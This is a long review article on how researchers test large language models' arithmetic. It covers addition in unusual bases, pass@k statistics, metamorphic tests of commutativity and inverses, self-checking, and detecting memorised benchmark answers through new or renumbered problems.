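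The most informative comparison in the table is between bases 8 and 9. Both use only ordinary digits, and addition follows the same steps in each, but with the plain prompt GPT-4 solved 82.3% of the sums in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9. A model that could apply the same carry rule in any base should not show such a gap. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, and Wu and colleagues attribute the better scores in those bases to how often they appear in training text.

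Wu and colleagues' argument from longer numbers is weaker. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% on two-digit sums to 83.4% on four-digit sums in base 10, and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They attribute the slower fall in base 10 to memorisation. But if each column has the same independent chance of error, doubling the number of digits squares the accuracy. That predicts 15% in base 9, almost exactly the observed score, and 96% in base 10, well above the observed 83.4%. Base-10 accuracy therefore fell faster than a constant error rate would imply. Recall is also an unlikely source of most of the answers, because there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers.

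Worked examples closed much of the gap. Given sixteen examples, GPT-4 solved 99.9% of two-digit sums in base 8 and between 86.9% and 88.7% in bases 9, 11 and 16. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained and that the gains were levelling off. But a model that reaches 88.4% in base 9 can apply the new rule most of the time, so its score of 38.6% without examples is a poor measure of what it could do. Wu and colleagues also conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

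### What has changed since 2023

Stronger models soon did much better. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* reports that GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem in a test with non-decimal bases, whether or not random tokens replaced the letters in the problems. Language models therefore do not inevitably fail in unusual bases.

In *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reused Wu and colleagues' arithmetic problems to test GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and other models. GPT-5 scored 88.2 out of 100 for identifying the condition that a problem varies, not for doing the addition, so this score can't be compared with GPT-4's accuracy on the sums.

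In the largest recent test, from October 2026, Liu and colleagues had eight reasoning models from 2025 add and multiply in both base 7 and base 10. The base-7 prompt included the valid digits and the rule that a column carries when it reaches 7, so the models did not have to work out the rule.

In base-10 addition, every model solved all 50 problems of each length, from one digit to ten, at least once in 32 attempts. In base-7 multiplication, the models left an average of 40% of the problems unsolved.

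Part of that 40% may be due to the limit on reply length rather than the arithmetic. Liu and colleagues cut off replies at 10,240 tokens. Replies averaged 7,391 tokens in base-7 multiplication, compared with 2,702 in base-10 addition, so many of the longer calculations were probably cut off before they finished. The grading program could also misread replies that had no boxed answer, because it took the last string of digits instead. If a reply ended "146 in base 7", it could have taken 7 as the answer.

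### One attempt and thirty-two

The same test shows how far a model's first answer can be from the best of many. These are some of the base-7 results for three models that DeepSeek trained on the reasoning of R1. The last column gives the share of problems that a model would solve within 32 attempts if it had the same chance on every problem and every try:

| Model and task | Solved at first attempt (%) | Solved within 32 (%) | Expected within 32 (%) |
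|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, three-digit addition | 8 | 98 | 93 |
| 14B, six-digit multiplication | 14 | 84 | 99 |
| 7B, four-digit multiplication | 0 | 26 | – |
| 1.5B, multiplication from seven digits | 0 | 0 | – |

The 1.5B model solved 49 of the 50 base-7 sums at least once in 32 attempts. This rules out a fixed decimal habit, which would produce the same wrong answer every time. On a single attempt, the model's addition does look like decimal habit. About 14% of random three-digit sums in base 7 have no carry and come out the same in decimal, so a model that ignored the base would have scored slightly more than 8%.

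A model can score high on pass@32, which counts a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts is correct, without adding reliably in base 7. Suppose a model chooses at random, column by column, whether to carry at seven or at ten. If all three columns of a sum reach seven and the two rules give different results in each, it gets the sum right one time in eight. Within 32 attempts it would succeed about 99% of the time, without following either rule consistently. Pass@1, the accuracy on one attempt, measures how far a user can trust an answer. Pass@32 shows researchers whether the model can produce the right answer, but not whether it can tell that answer from the wrong ones.

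The 14B model solved fewer multiplication problems within 32 attempts than its first-attempt score would predict if all the problems were equally hard for it, which suggests that some were much harder than others. The evidence is weak because the first-attempt score is based on 50 answers. A true success rate of 6% per attempt would be just compatible with that score and would predict that the model solves 86% of the problems within 32 attempts, close to what it achieved. The 7B model's first-attempt score of zero is similarly imprecise, since the model solved 13 of the 50 problems on later attempts. On the long multiplications, the 1.5B model failed all 1,600 attempts at each length, so its average success rate there is below about 0.2%.

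A tester can get a steadier estimate by using all the answers. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, give the usual formula. If c of the n answers to a problem are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. With 4 correct answers out of 32, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@8 is already 70%.

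### Coverage lost in training

Nguyen and colleagues found that training a model to reason by imitating worked solutions often raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k for large k, a loss they call coverage shrinkage. They trace it to points where a solution takes one of several possible paths without explaining why.

One of their experiments used chains of simple sums, such as n = 10 and m = n + 12. Each problem began with two possible chains, only one of which led to the variable in the question. When the training solutions simply started with the right chain, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@k for large k rose and then fell. This fall did not occur when the solutions worked backwards from the question, which removed the need to choose a chain.

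They also found a loss on GSM8K's word problems, and they recovered some of it by making models begin their answers with different words. With this method, further training raised a small Qwen model's chance of solving a problem in one try (pass@1) from 36% to 42%, while its chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 tries (pass@32) barely changed, going from 88% to 87%.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the first word of a model's reasoning also affects its performance on sums in other bases. Making a model begin with "Okay" tended to produce longer reasoning with more checking, and it raised performance on these sums by up to 60%. Repeated attempts that all begin in the usual way may therefore miss a method that the model could have used, though the study did not measure coverage shrinkage on these sums.

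In their example, the 8B Llama model trained on R1's reasoning had to add 66 and 50 in base 7. In its default reply, the model worked out that 6 + 5 is eleven, which leaves 4 and carries 1, but it still gave the decimal answer, 116. When its reasoning had to begin with "Okay", the model reached the correct answer, 146, by two methods and used one to check the other.

### Converting to decimal and back

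One of those two methods was to do the addition in decimal. The model worked out that 66 in base 7 is 6 × 7 + 6 = 48 and that 50 is 5 × 7 = 35. It added these to get 83, then converted the sum back to base 7. Since 83 is one forty-nine, four sevens and six ones, the result was 146.

Converting to decimal, adding and converting back is a sound method that works in any base. But as with symbols translated back into digits, a correct answer doesn't show how the model does the decimal sum, and the model never has to use the carry rule of base 7. Wu and colleagues suggest, in discussing a similar indirect method in music, that relying on it may be a sign of overfitting to the usual conditions. That seems too harsh for arithmetic, since many people who understand base 7 would also convert.

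The detour through decimal can also introduce new errors. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a base-2 problem in which the open model OLMo 2 correctly multiplied 100101100 by 0.1, which is a half in base 2, and got 10010110. It then gave the decimal value of that number as 180 instead of 150. The problem itself looks faulty, because the 0.1 was probably a tenth in the original decimal version and was never converted to base 2.

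OLMo 2's accuracy on formulas fell from 89.8% to 39.3% when Li and colleagues rewrote them in rarer forms. These forms included base 2, longer numbers and decimal fractions, so the combined result doesn't show how much of the fall came from the change of base.

Wrong answers can help show which method a model used. In base 7, 66 + 50 is 146. If the model adds directly but drops the last carry, it gets 46. If it converts to decimal and gets a sum of 84 instead of 83, its final answer is 150, with two digits wrong. Longer numbers also make conversion harder relative to direct addition. Converting a ten-digit base-7 number involves multiples of 7⁹, or 40,353,607, whereas direct addition still takes one short step per column.

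The written working is also useful evidence, though it can contradict the answer, as in the 116 example. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* used GPT-5 mini to check the carrying and borrowing in the solutions separately, because a correct answer can come with an incoherent explanation.

### How the base affects learning

The base can also change how many examples a model needs to learn an operation. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on one step of the Collatz sequence. Transformers are the type of network behind large language models. The step halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. The network read the digits of n in a given base and wrote the digits of the result. All the numbers lay between 1 and 200,000, and the test numbers were not in the training set.

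The bases differ in how far a carry can travel. To compute 3n + 1, we multiply each digit by 3 and add the incoming carry, which is 0, 1 or 2. For the digit 2, this gives 6, 7 or 8. In base 6, all three values produce a carry of 1, so the incoming carry doesn't affect the next column. In base 8, only the value 8 produces a carry, so a change far to the right can affect digits on the left.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez summarises this in a carry measure, which compares how the outgoing carries are distributed over all digits for different incoming carries. It is zero when 3 divides the base and 1/b for the other bases b in the study. Before training, she predicted that bases with a measure of zero would need fewer examples. The last column gives the number of training integers at which accuracy reached 90%, averaged over two runs:

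| Base | Carry measure | Digits in 200,000 | Training integers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 7 | 410 |
| 12 | 0 | 5 | 1,700 |
| 24 | 0 | 4 | 2,030 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 5 | 5,460 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 6 | 6,230 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 18 | 7,330 |

Base 6 needed about a fifteenth as many examples as base 8, even though its numbers are longer. When the rule was changed to 5n + 1, carries no longer propagated in bases 10 and 20, which became the easy bases. Base 10 then needed about 470 integers, while the number needed for base 6 rose from 410 to roughly 10,000. This is strong evidence that the difference comes from carries rather than some general advantage of base 6. The measure doesn't explain why base 6 needed fewer examples than bases 12 and 24, for which it is also zero.

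The base may affect what a network learns as well as how fast. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), researchers could read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 from a network trained on base-10 addition, and the remainders for 3, 5 and 15 from one trained in base 15. They found no such structure in base 16. They suggest this is because 10 and 15 split into factors with no common divisor greater than 1, while 16 does not.

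The Collatz results suggest that large models need more examples to learn carries that depend on distant digits. With enough data, the networks in the study reached full accuracy in every base, so the results don't show that large models cannot learn a difficult base. The networks were also far smaller than large language models, learned only one operation, and never had to handle numbers longer than those in training.

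The carry measure also can't explain the pattern in GPT-4's sums. When we add two numbers in base b, a column passes on an incoming carry if its digits sum to b − 1, which has a probability of 1/b for random digits. The measure is therefore 1/b, and base 9 should be slightly easier than base 8. GPT-4 did far worse in base 9, so its accuracy on these sums probably depends much more on how often a base appears in the training text than on how carries behave in that base.

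## Testing whether the laws of arithmetic hold

Some tests need no new symbols or carry rules. Addition obeys a few laws that let a tester rewrite a sum without changing its value, so a model's answers to the two versions should agree. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. As *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it checks relations between a program's outputs instead of comparing each output with a known answer. These are the main relations for addition:

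| Change | Example | What it can reveal beyond accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the operands (commutativity) | 4827 + 3196 and 3196 + 4827 | Whether success depends on which number comes first |
| Regroup the terms (associativity) | (48 + 27) + 96 and 48 + (27 + 96) | Whether success depends on the route to the total |
| Add zero (identity) | 48 + 27 and 48 + 0 + 27 | Whether a term that changes nothing still affects the answer |
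| Undo the addition (inverse) | 4827 + 3196 = 8023, then 8023 − 3196 | Whether skill at adding extends to the reverse operation |

These laws can also expose wrong answers that look right. *Sketchpad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217 of 220 long-arithmetic problems. Its three errors, on sums of 300 and 1,000 digits, were complete answers in the same form as the correct ones. A user without an answer key could catch such an error by asking for the sum again with the numbers swapped and comparing the two answers, unless the model made the same mistake both times.

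### Swapped operands and the role of chance

Yan and colleagues count a violation of commutativity when a model answers a pair correctly in one order and incorrectly in the other. They report violations in up to 20% of their 50,000 pairs, but their table shows 27% for Llama 3.1 8B.

A model that makes random mistakes will produce many such mismatches even if order means nothing to it. Suppose it is right with probability p in each order and its errors in the two orders are independent. It then gets the first order right and the second wrong in p(1 − p) of the pairs, and exactly one of the two right in 2p(1 − p). The last two columns below apply these formulas to the models' accuracies and are not figures from the study:

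| Model | Accuracy (%) | Reported violations | Expected, one direction | Expected, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.00 | 7,442 | 7,055 | 14,110 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.34 | 13,324 | 12,278 | 24,556 |

The paper is unclear about which column applies. Its table caption describes the counts as pairs where the model solves A + B but fails B + A, while the text adds "or vice versa". The counts are 5% to 9% above the baseline if they cover one direction, but only a little over half the baseline if they cover both.

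Yan and colleagues measured accuracy at temperature 0.7, which adds some randomness to the choice of each token, but the violation counts come from temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most likely token. An accuracy of 81.8% at temperature 0 would be enough to explain Qwen's count in one direction. Llama's count is too high for any accuracy to explain, because p(1 − p) is at most a quarter, or 12,500 pairs.

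The baseline also assumes that all sums are equally hard. If pair i has its own probability pᵢ of success, the same in both orders, the expected share of violations in one direction is

average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = p(1 − p) − variance of pᵢ.

For example, a model that always solves 66% of the pairs and solves the rest half the time also has an accuracy of 83%, but it would produce 4,250 violations in one direction instead of the simple baseline's 7,055. The simple baseline is therefore the most that chance would produce on average. A count clearly above it is evidence that order matters, but a count below it doesn't show that order is irrelevant. The counts make more sense if they cover both directions, since some sums are surely harder than others.

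A raw violation rate shows that a user may get a different answer by swapping the numbers, but not that the model has failed to learn that A + B equals B + A. The rate is also low for both very good and very bad models, because getting both orders wrong doesn't count as a violation.

Repeated samples provide the study's best evidence that order matters, though it concerns only 0.3% to 3.5% of the pairs. Yan and colleagues also counted the pairs with a violation in all ten of a model's answers at temperature 0.7. If a model had the same chance of success in both orders, a single sample would produce a violation at most half the time, and ten in a row would occur for at most one pair in 1,024, or about 49 in 50,000. Qwen2.5-7B had 151 such pairs, Llama 3.1 70B had 253, Llama 3 70B had 432, and Llama 3.3 70B had 1,771.

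Llama 3.1 8B had only six such pairs. Yan and colleagues take the higher counts of some larger models as a sign that scale doesn't bring deeper understanding. But a small model's answers may vary too much from sample to sample to produce the same mismatch ten times.

The counts at temperature 0 also depend too much on how many of the ten answers must show a violation. Answers at that setting should be nearly identical, so requiring a violation in all ten instead of five should hardly change the count. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowers the count from 7,442 to 3,402. Asking for A + B twice would be a useful control. If two answers to the same question disagree as often as answers to A + B and B + A, swapping the numbers has made no difference.

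The order of the operands can matter much more when they differ in length. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tested the small model Gemma 2 2B on every combination of operand lengths from one to eight digits, with 1,000 sums for each. Accuracy tended to be higher when the longer number came first, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points at this sample size. Much of Yan and colleagues' data pairs numbers of the same length, which would hide this effect.

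### Learning a law without learning to add

A model can also pass the swap test without being able to add. Chang, Lin and Wu (2024) showed this in *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, after resetting its weights to erase everything it had learned. They trained it on sums of six numbers modulo 7, 11 or 13, where only the remainder after division counts, so 3 + 5 is 1 modulo 7. For each sum in the commutativity test, the training data included one ordering of the terms, and the test used other orderings.

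The model exceeded 99% accuracy on reordered sums once the training data included between 10,000 and 20,000 examples of reordering. It needed only about 1,000 examples to handle added zeros.

Chang and colleagues also invented an operation whose results were random but stayed the same when the terms were swapped. The model learned to handle swapped terms as well for this operation as for addition. Since there was nothing to calculate, it must have learned that order doesn't matter and reused the result it had seen for the other order. A network can therefore learn commutativity from examples, but respecting commutativity is weak evidence that it has a procedure for adding.

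Chang and colleagues included three operations for which order matters, to stop the model from ignoring position. Subtraction can serve the same purpose in a test of a language model. A model that ignores order would pass the swap test on 8 + 3 and 3 + 8, but it would also give the same answer to 8 − 3 and 3 − 8.

In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) measured how often a network gives the same answer to both orders of a sum, whether or not the answer is right. They point out that this measure needs a baseline too, because a perfect look-up table would always give the same answer to both orders. They therefore compared it with how often the network gives the same answer to unrelated sums with equal results, such as 36 + 59 and 40 + 55.

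In small networks learning addition modulo 100, agreement between swapped sums (a + b and b + a) rose faster during training than agreement between unrelated sums, which suggests that the networks learned something about order. When Kvinge and colleagues left a number out of the training data entirely, agreement on sums with that number dropped early and did not recover, though it stayed above chance. They conclude that the networks learned some notion of commutativity, but not a robust one.

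### Adding zeros and regrouping

Adding zero should be easy because it leaves a sum unchanged. In *Exploring Group and Symmetry Principles in Large Language Models*, Imani and Palangi (2024) asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to add long strings of ones. GPT-4 was always right when adding 5 to 35 ones. When the researchers inserted zeros, accuracy began to drop in sums with more than five ones and reached 0% after about 15 ones. Accuracy fell most when the zeros were scattered at random and least when they were at the end.

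Length alone can't explain this, because 16 ones and 4 zeros make only 20 terms. A more likely reason is that a model can total a string of ones by estimating how many terms it has instead of adding them, and this method fails when some terms are zeros. The smaller Mistral 7B's usual answer was 6 when the correct sum was 5, which is what it would get by counting one zero as a term. The two GPT models tended to answer 50 or 100 for any sum of about that size, which is why their accuracy also seemed to recover at exactly 50 and 100 ones.

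Studies of networks trained from scratch disagree about whether they learn that adding zero leaves a number unchanged, because the studies test different things. Chang and colleagues trained their model on each test sum without the zero, so it only had to ignore the extra term. Kvinge and colleagues tested whether a network outputs g for g + 0 when g never appeared as an input in training, and no network did so reliably. This test is very demanding, because the network has little basis for connecting g as an input with the same number as an output.

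*In-Context Algebra* points out that a model may also answer a question about zero by copying the same fact from earlier in the prompt, without knowing how zero works. To distinguish copying from this knowledge, the paper used sequences that revealed which symbol acted as zero but left out the fact being tested. Its small model got at least 99% of these right.

For associativity, Imani and Palangi split each string of ones into two parts and had the model add each part, then the two results. This raised accuracy, especially when the parts were similar in length. But they did the regrouping themselves, so the gain shows that shorter sums are easier but isn't evidence that the model has learned the law. A direct test would give the model both groupings of the same three numbers and compare its answers. It would also need a baseline, because the carries at each step can differ. In (48 + 27)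 + 96, the first step gives 75 with one carry, while in 48 + (27 + 96) it gives 123 with two.

### Undoing an addition

A tester who asks for 4827 + 3196 can then ask for 8023 − 3196, which should give 4827. The second question has to go in a separate conversation, or the model can copy 4827 from the first. Researchers also invert whole word problems, mainly to detect memorised answers.

A failed undoing test does not show whether the addition or the subtraction went wrong. In Yan and colleagues' trials, Qwen2.5-7B solved 83% of additions but only 43.88% of subtractions. If errors in the two were independent, the model would get both right about 36% of the time, and most failures of the undoing test would come from subtraction errors.

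Imani and Palangi avoided subtracting large numbers by adding as many ones as minus ones, so the answer was always 0. They acknowledge that a model biased towards 0 would pass. Using unequal numbers of ones and minus ones would prevent this.

Negative answers cause a separate problem. Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, tested eight open models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. They used numbers that fit in one token, which for the Qwen3 and Gemma 2 models meant single digits. Before tuning, most of the models could subtract a smaller number from a larger one but failed when the result was negative. These are some of the scores for negative results, as percentages of correct answers:

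| Model | Before tuning | Before tuning, ignoring the sign | With five examples, ignoring the sign | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 3.70 | 95.55 | 99.09 | 99.54 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.22 | 49.11 | 90.71 | 99.91 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.44 | 36.89 | 96.44 | 100.00 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.67 | 33.78 | 92.00 | 100.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.44 | 72.44 | 90.67 | 100.00 |

Jobanputra and colleagues conclude that the models often calculate the right size but leave out the minus sign. This explains nearly all of OLMo 2 13B's errors. Without worked examples, the other models in the table made many errors that a missing sign can't explain. With five examples, the models mostly got the size right, but only 4.89% of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct when the sign also had to be right.

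Writing a − b as −b + a gave the same pattern, so the form of the question wasn't the cause. Three of the models also had the information they needed, since a simple classifier could tell from their internal states, with more than 99% accuracy, whether the result should be negative.

Instruction tuning nearly removed the problem, and all eight tuned models scored between 88% and 100%. Jobanputra and colleagues suspect that the tuning data contained similar subtractions. The tuned models could also write up to 500 tokens, compared with 20 for the untuned models, and the extra space to write out their working may have helped. In the undoing test, testers can avoid negative results by starting from sums of positive numbers.

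### Calculating an answer and checking it

A model may produce a correct sum but fail to recognise it as correct. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8 but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce a test of whether a model agrees with its own answers.

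A model that approved every answer would agree with itself perfectly, so the researchers asked each model to write one correct and one incorrect answer to the same problem. They then had it judge an answer without telling it which kind it was. On additions and subtractions of up to five digits, GPT-4's judgement matched the kind of answer it had been asked to write 75.6% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the open model Alpaca-30B and 50% for guessing.

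*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) corrects such scores for chance. The corrected score is (C − c)/(1 − c), where C is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected from guessing. The formula gives 51% for GPT-4 and 8% for Alpaca-30B.

A model can be consistent and still be wrong. The test can also penalize a model for correcting itself: if the model presents a wrong answer as correct and then rejects it, the test counts the rejection as an inconsistency. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on general concepts instead of arithmetic. In a set of medical cases, the more consistent models were more likely to repeat known mistakes.

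Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, separated calculating from checking more directly. They gave four models of about 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters short solutions to word problems involving sums such as 5 + 8, and asked whether each solution was valid. Some solutions stated that 5 + 8 = 16 but concluded that Jane has 13 apples. Others made the same error and concluded that she has 16.

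All four models calculated the sums with 100% accuracy but had great difficulty with repeated errors. Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 60% of the contradictory cases right but only 12% of the repeated errors. To succeed, a model had to reject the faulty solution and accept a matching correct one, so random guessing would score 25% and approving everything would score zero. Qwen scored below the 25% expected from guessing because it had a strong tendency to approve solutions.

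Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the failure to parts of the network that check whether the two stated numbers match. These parts work in the middle layers, before the later layers have finished calculating the correct sum, so the check can't use it. Copying information from a later layer back into an early one raised Qwen's accuracy on repeated errors by about 81 percentage points.

This explanation applies to a model that must give its verdict immediately, not to one that can first write out 5 + 8 = 13. A test of checking should therefore include repeated errors and report whether the model could write out its working first.

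Training a model to produce better answers may not make it better at checking them. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that models trained only to generate solutions improved little as checkers, and some got worse, while models trained to verify their own work improved markedly. Models can also be better at checking steps than at producing them. On hard mathematics problems, *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that three models judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they had produced correct steps. A model that approved every step would score the same on both, so these models must have caught some of their own errors.

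## Testing whether benchmark answers were memorised

A model could have memorised the answers to published word problems, though not to most twenty-digit sums. GSM8K has been public since 2021, with a worked solution to every question. In one of its problems, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. The answer is 48 + 24 = 72. A model trained on this problem and its solution often enough can write 72, and even the steps before it, without working anything out.

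Testers can remove the benefit of such contamination by changing the problem, but every change also affects something besides memory:

| Version | Example | Answer | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 clips in April, half as many in May. How many in total? | 72 | – |
| New problem of the same kind | A baker sells 35 loaves on Monday and 12 fewer on Tuesday. How many in total? | 58 | Story, wording, numbers and possibly difficulty |
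| Renumbered | 30 clips in April, a fifth as many in May. How many in total? | 36 | Size of the numbers and ease of the calculation |
| Inverted | 72 clips in total, half as many in May as in April. How many in April? | 48 | Direction of the reasoning, and the old answer is now in the question |

### Completing questions from partial text

The most direct sign of contamination is that a model can recite the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models complete questions from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, after seeing only the beginning of each. One problem is to find how many whole numbers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question and gave the right answer, 7, while Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

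The table shows how often models completed a question word for word when given its first 60%. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students. LiveMathBench is a collection of questions, and its May 2025 version was new at the time.

| Model | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | LiveMathBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
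| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The contrast between old and new questions is strong evidence that the Qwen models had seen the old ones, but it doesn't establish that they recalled the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions correctly, almost the same as the share whose missing text it restored. It could have restored the text and then solved the problems in the ordinary way.

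For a comparison free of contamination, Wu and colleagues used a program to generate new calculations with 1 to 20 steps, 1,000 for each number of steps. The calculations combine whole numbers from 0 to 100 with fractions, squares and cubes. In the usual chat format, the Qwen2.5 models became gradually less accurate as the number of steps grew, as we would expect from models that calculate and sometimes make mistakes.

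These calculations also helped explain a strange result from reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model using rewards for its answers. Other researchers had found that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but on the new calculations only correct rewards produced steady improvement. They conclude that random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised answers.

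That is plausible, but the two tests differ in more than contamination. One of the new calculations, whose answer is 8586.00036544592, has little in common with a competition problem. The researchers also gave partial credit for close answers only on the new calculations. They acknowledge that much of the gain on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to the chat format.

Failing to find traces of memorisation is much weaker evidence than finding them. In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) deliberately overtrained three models on 200 problems each, with up to 20 passes, and then tried to tell those problems from 200 unseen ones. Measures based on the probability a model assigns to the correct answer scored between 0.51 and 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One model scored 0.649 before this training, so even the highest scores were not a reliable sign of memorisation.

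### New problems of the same kind

In May 2024, Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI replaced the whole test. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, they had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that imitates GSM8K. The writers saw three GSM8K examples and wrote a new problem with a set number of steps, without help from a language model. A second person then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team removed another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, because models do worse with larger numbers.

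A drop in accuracy on the new problems is evidence of memorisation only if they are no harder than the old ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked people to pick the one new problem out of five. The participants were right 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. By these measures, the new set was no harder and perhaps slightly easier.

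The worst models scored about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and most of the Mistral models did worse on them at almost every size, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. With about 1,200 problems, a single model can show a gap of roughly three points by chance, so a drop across a model family is better evidence than a drop in one model. Even the affected models could solve problems they had never seen. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

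Memorised answers are only one possible cause of the gap. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions and compared this with the size of the model's gap. The rank correlation was 0.36, which accounts for only about 13% of the variation in rank. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B had one of the largest gaps but assigned the text a relatively low probability. The Llemma models, whose training data contain a few GSM8K problems, had almost no gap. Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark indirectly, by training it on similar problems or by releasing whichever version scores best.

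Zhang and colleagues committed to publishing GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest. Once the problems are public, they can enter training data, so GSM1k offers less protection against contamination in later models.

### Renumbering a problem

Writing a new test takes many people, but a program can renumber an old one almost at once. To renumber Natalia's problem, we first write its calculation as a + a/d, where a is the number of clips in April and d is 2 for "half". With a = 30 and d = 5, she sells 30 clips in April and a fifth as many in May, and the new answer is 30 + 6 = 36. A model's output can then show more than whether it was right:

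| Output | Likely source |
|---|---|
| 36 | Correct calculation |
| 72 | Recall of the old answer |
| 45 | New number with the old "half": 30 + 15 |
| 57.6 | Old number with the new "fifth": 48 + 9.6 |
| 6 | Clips sold in May only |

An output of 72 would show that the model had recalled the old answer, because no likely slip produces 72 from 30 and a fifth. The tester has to choose new numbers for which neither the correct calculation nor a likely slip gives 72. If Natalia sells 24 clips and then twice as many, the total is still 72, and a recalled answer would count as correct. If she sells 72 and then a third as many, the total is 96, but a model that only copied the first number would seem to have recalled the old answer.

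Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made this kind of test well known with *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. Accuracy varied between versions and generally fell when only the numbers changed. The researchers suggested that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

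A small drop is weak evidence for that conclusion. The original score comes from only 100 questions, so at 90% accuracy it has a margin of error of up to six points either way. Generating 50 new versions makes the new average more precise, but not the original score. Scores also vary between versions by chance. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on 50 sets of 100 questions will typically range from about 83% to 97%.

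Drops in many models' scores are harder to attribute to chance, but the drops aren't independent of each other, because every model answered versions of the same 100 problems. If the new numbers are larger or divide less neatly, all the models will tend to do worse. A fairer comparison would match the new numbers to the old ones in size and number of carries. If scores still dropped, that would be evidence that familiarity with the original problems had helped, though it wouldn't show that the models couldn't reason.

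### An automatic renumbering test from June 2026

Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, automated the whole process, so that nobody has to write templates by hand. Natalia's new numbers, 30 and a fifth, come from their paper. GPT-OSS 120B does the language work, and ordinary code checks it:

1. The model writes the problem's calculation as a formula with named quantities. The code confirms that the original numbers give the original answer.
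2. The model marks which quantities can change and what limits apply, for example that a number of people must be whole and positive.
3. The model proposes new values, and the code computes the new answer from the formula.
4. The model lists every phrase that has to change, and the code replaces exactly those phrases. This matters because a problem may mention the same quantity twice.
5. The code looks for leftover old numbers, missing new ones and garbled text, and discards doubtful cases.

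Barker and colleagues used word problems from GSM8K and two simpler collections, MAWPS and MultiArith. They changed the numbers only in problems that GPT-OSS had solved in their original form. Of 1,885 such problems from GSM8K, 732 passed every check, compared with 1,597 of 1,700 from MAWPS and 570 of 593 from MultiArith. The GSM8K problems were harder to edit safely because their wording was longer and more varied.

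They then tested three models on the renumbered problems. The original scores cover all the problems in each sample, including those that they didn't renumber:

| Model | GSM8K, original (%) | GSM8K, renumbered (%) | MAWPS, original (%) | MAWPS, renumbered (%) | MultiArith, original (%) | MultiArith, renumbered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.35 | 74.18 | 94.47 | 98.25 | 97.83 | 98.42 |
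| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 82.95 | 80.60 | 88.43 | 96.62 | 95.67 | 98.25 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.25 | 87.84 | 95.94 | 98.81 | 98.83 | 100.00 |

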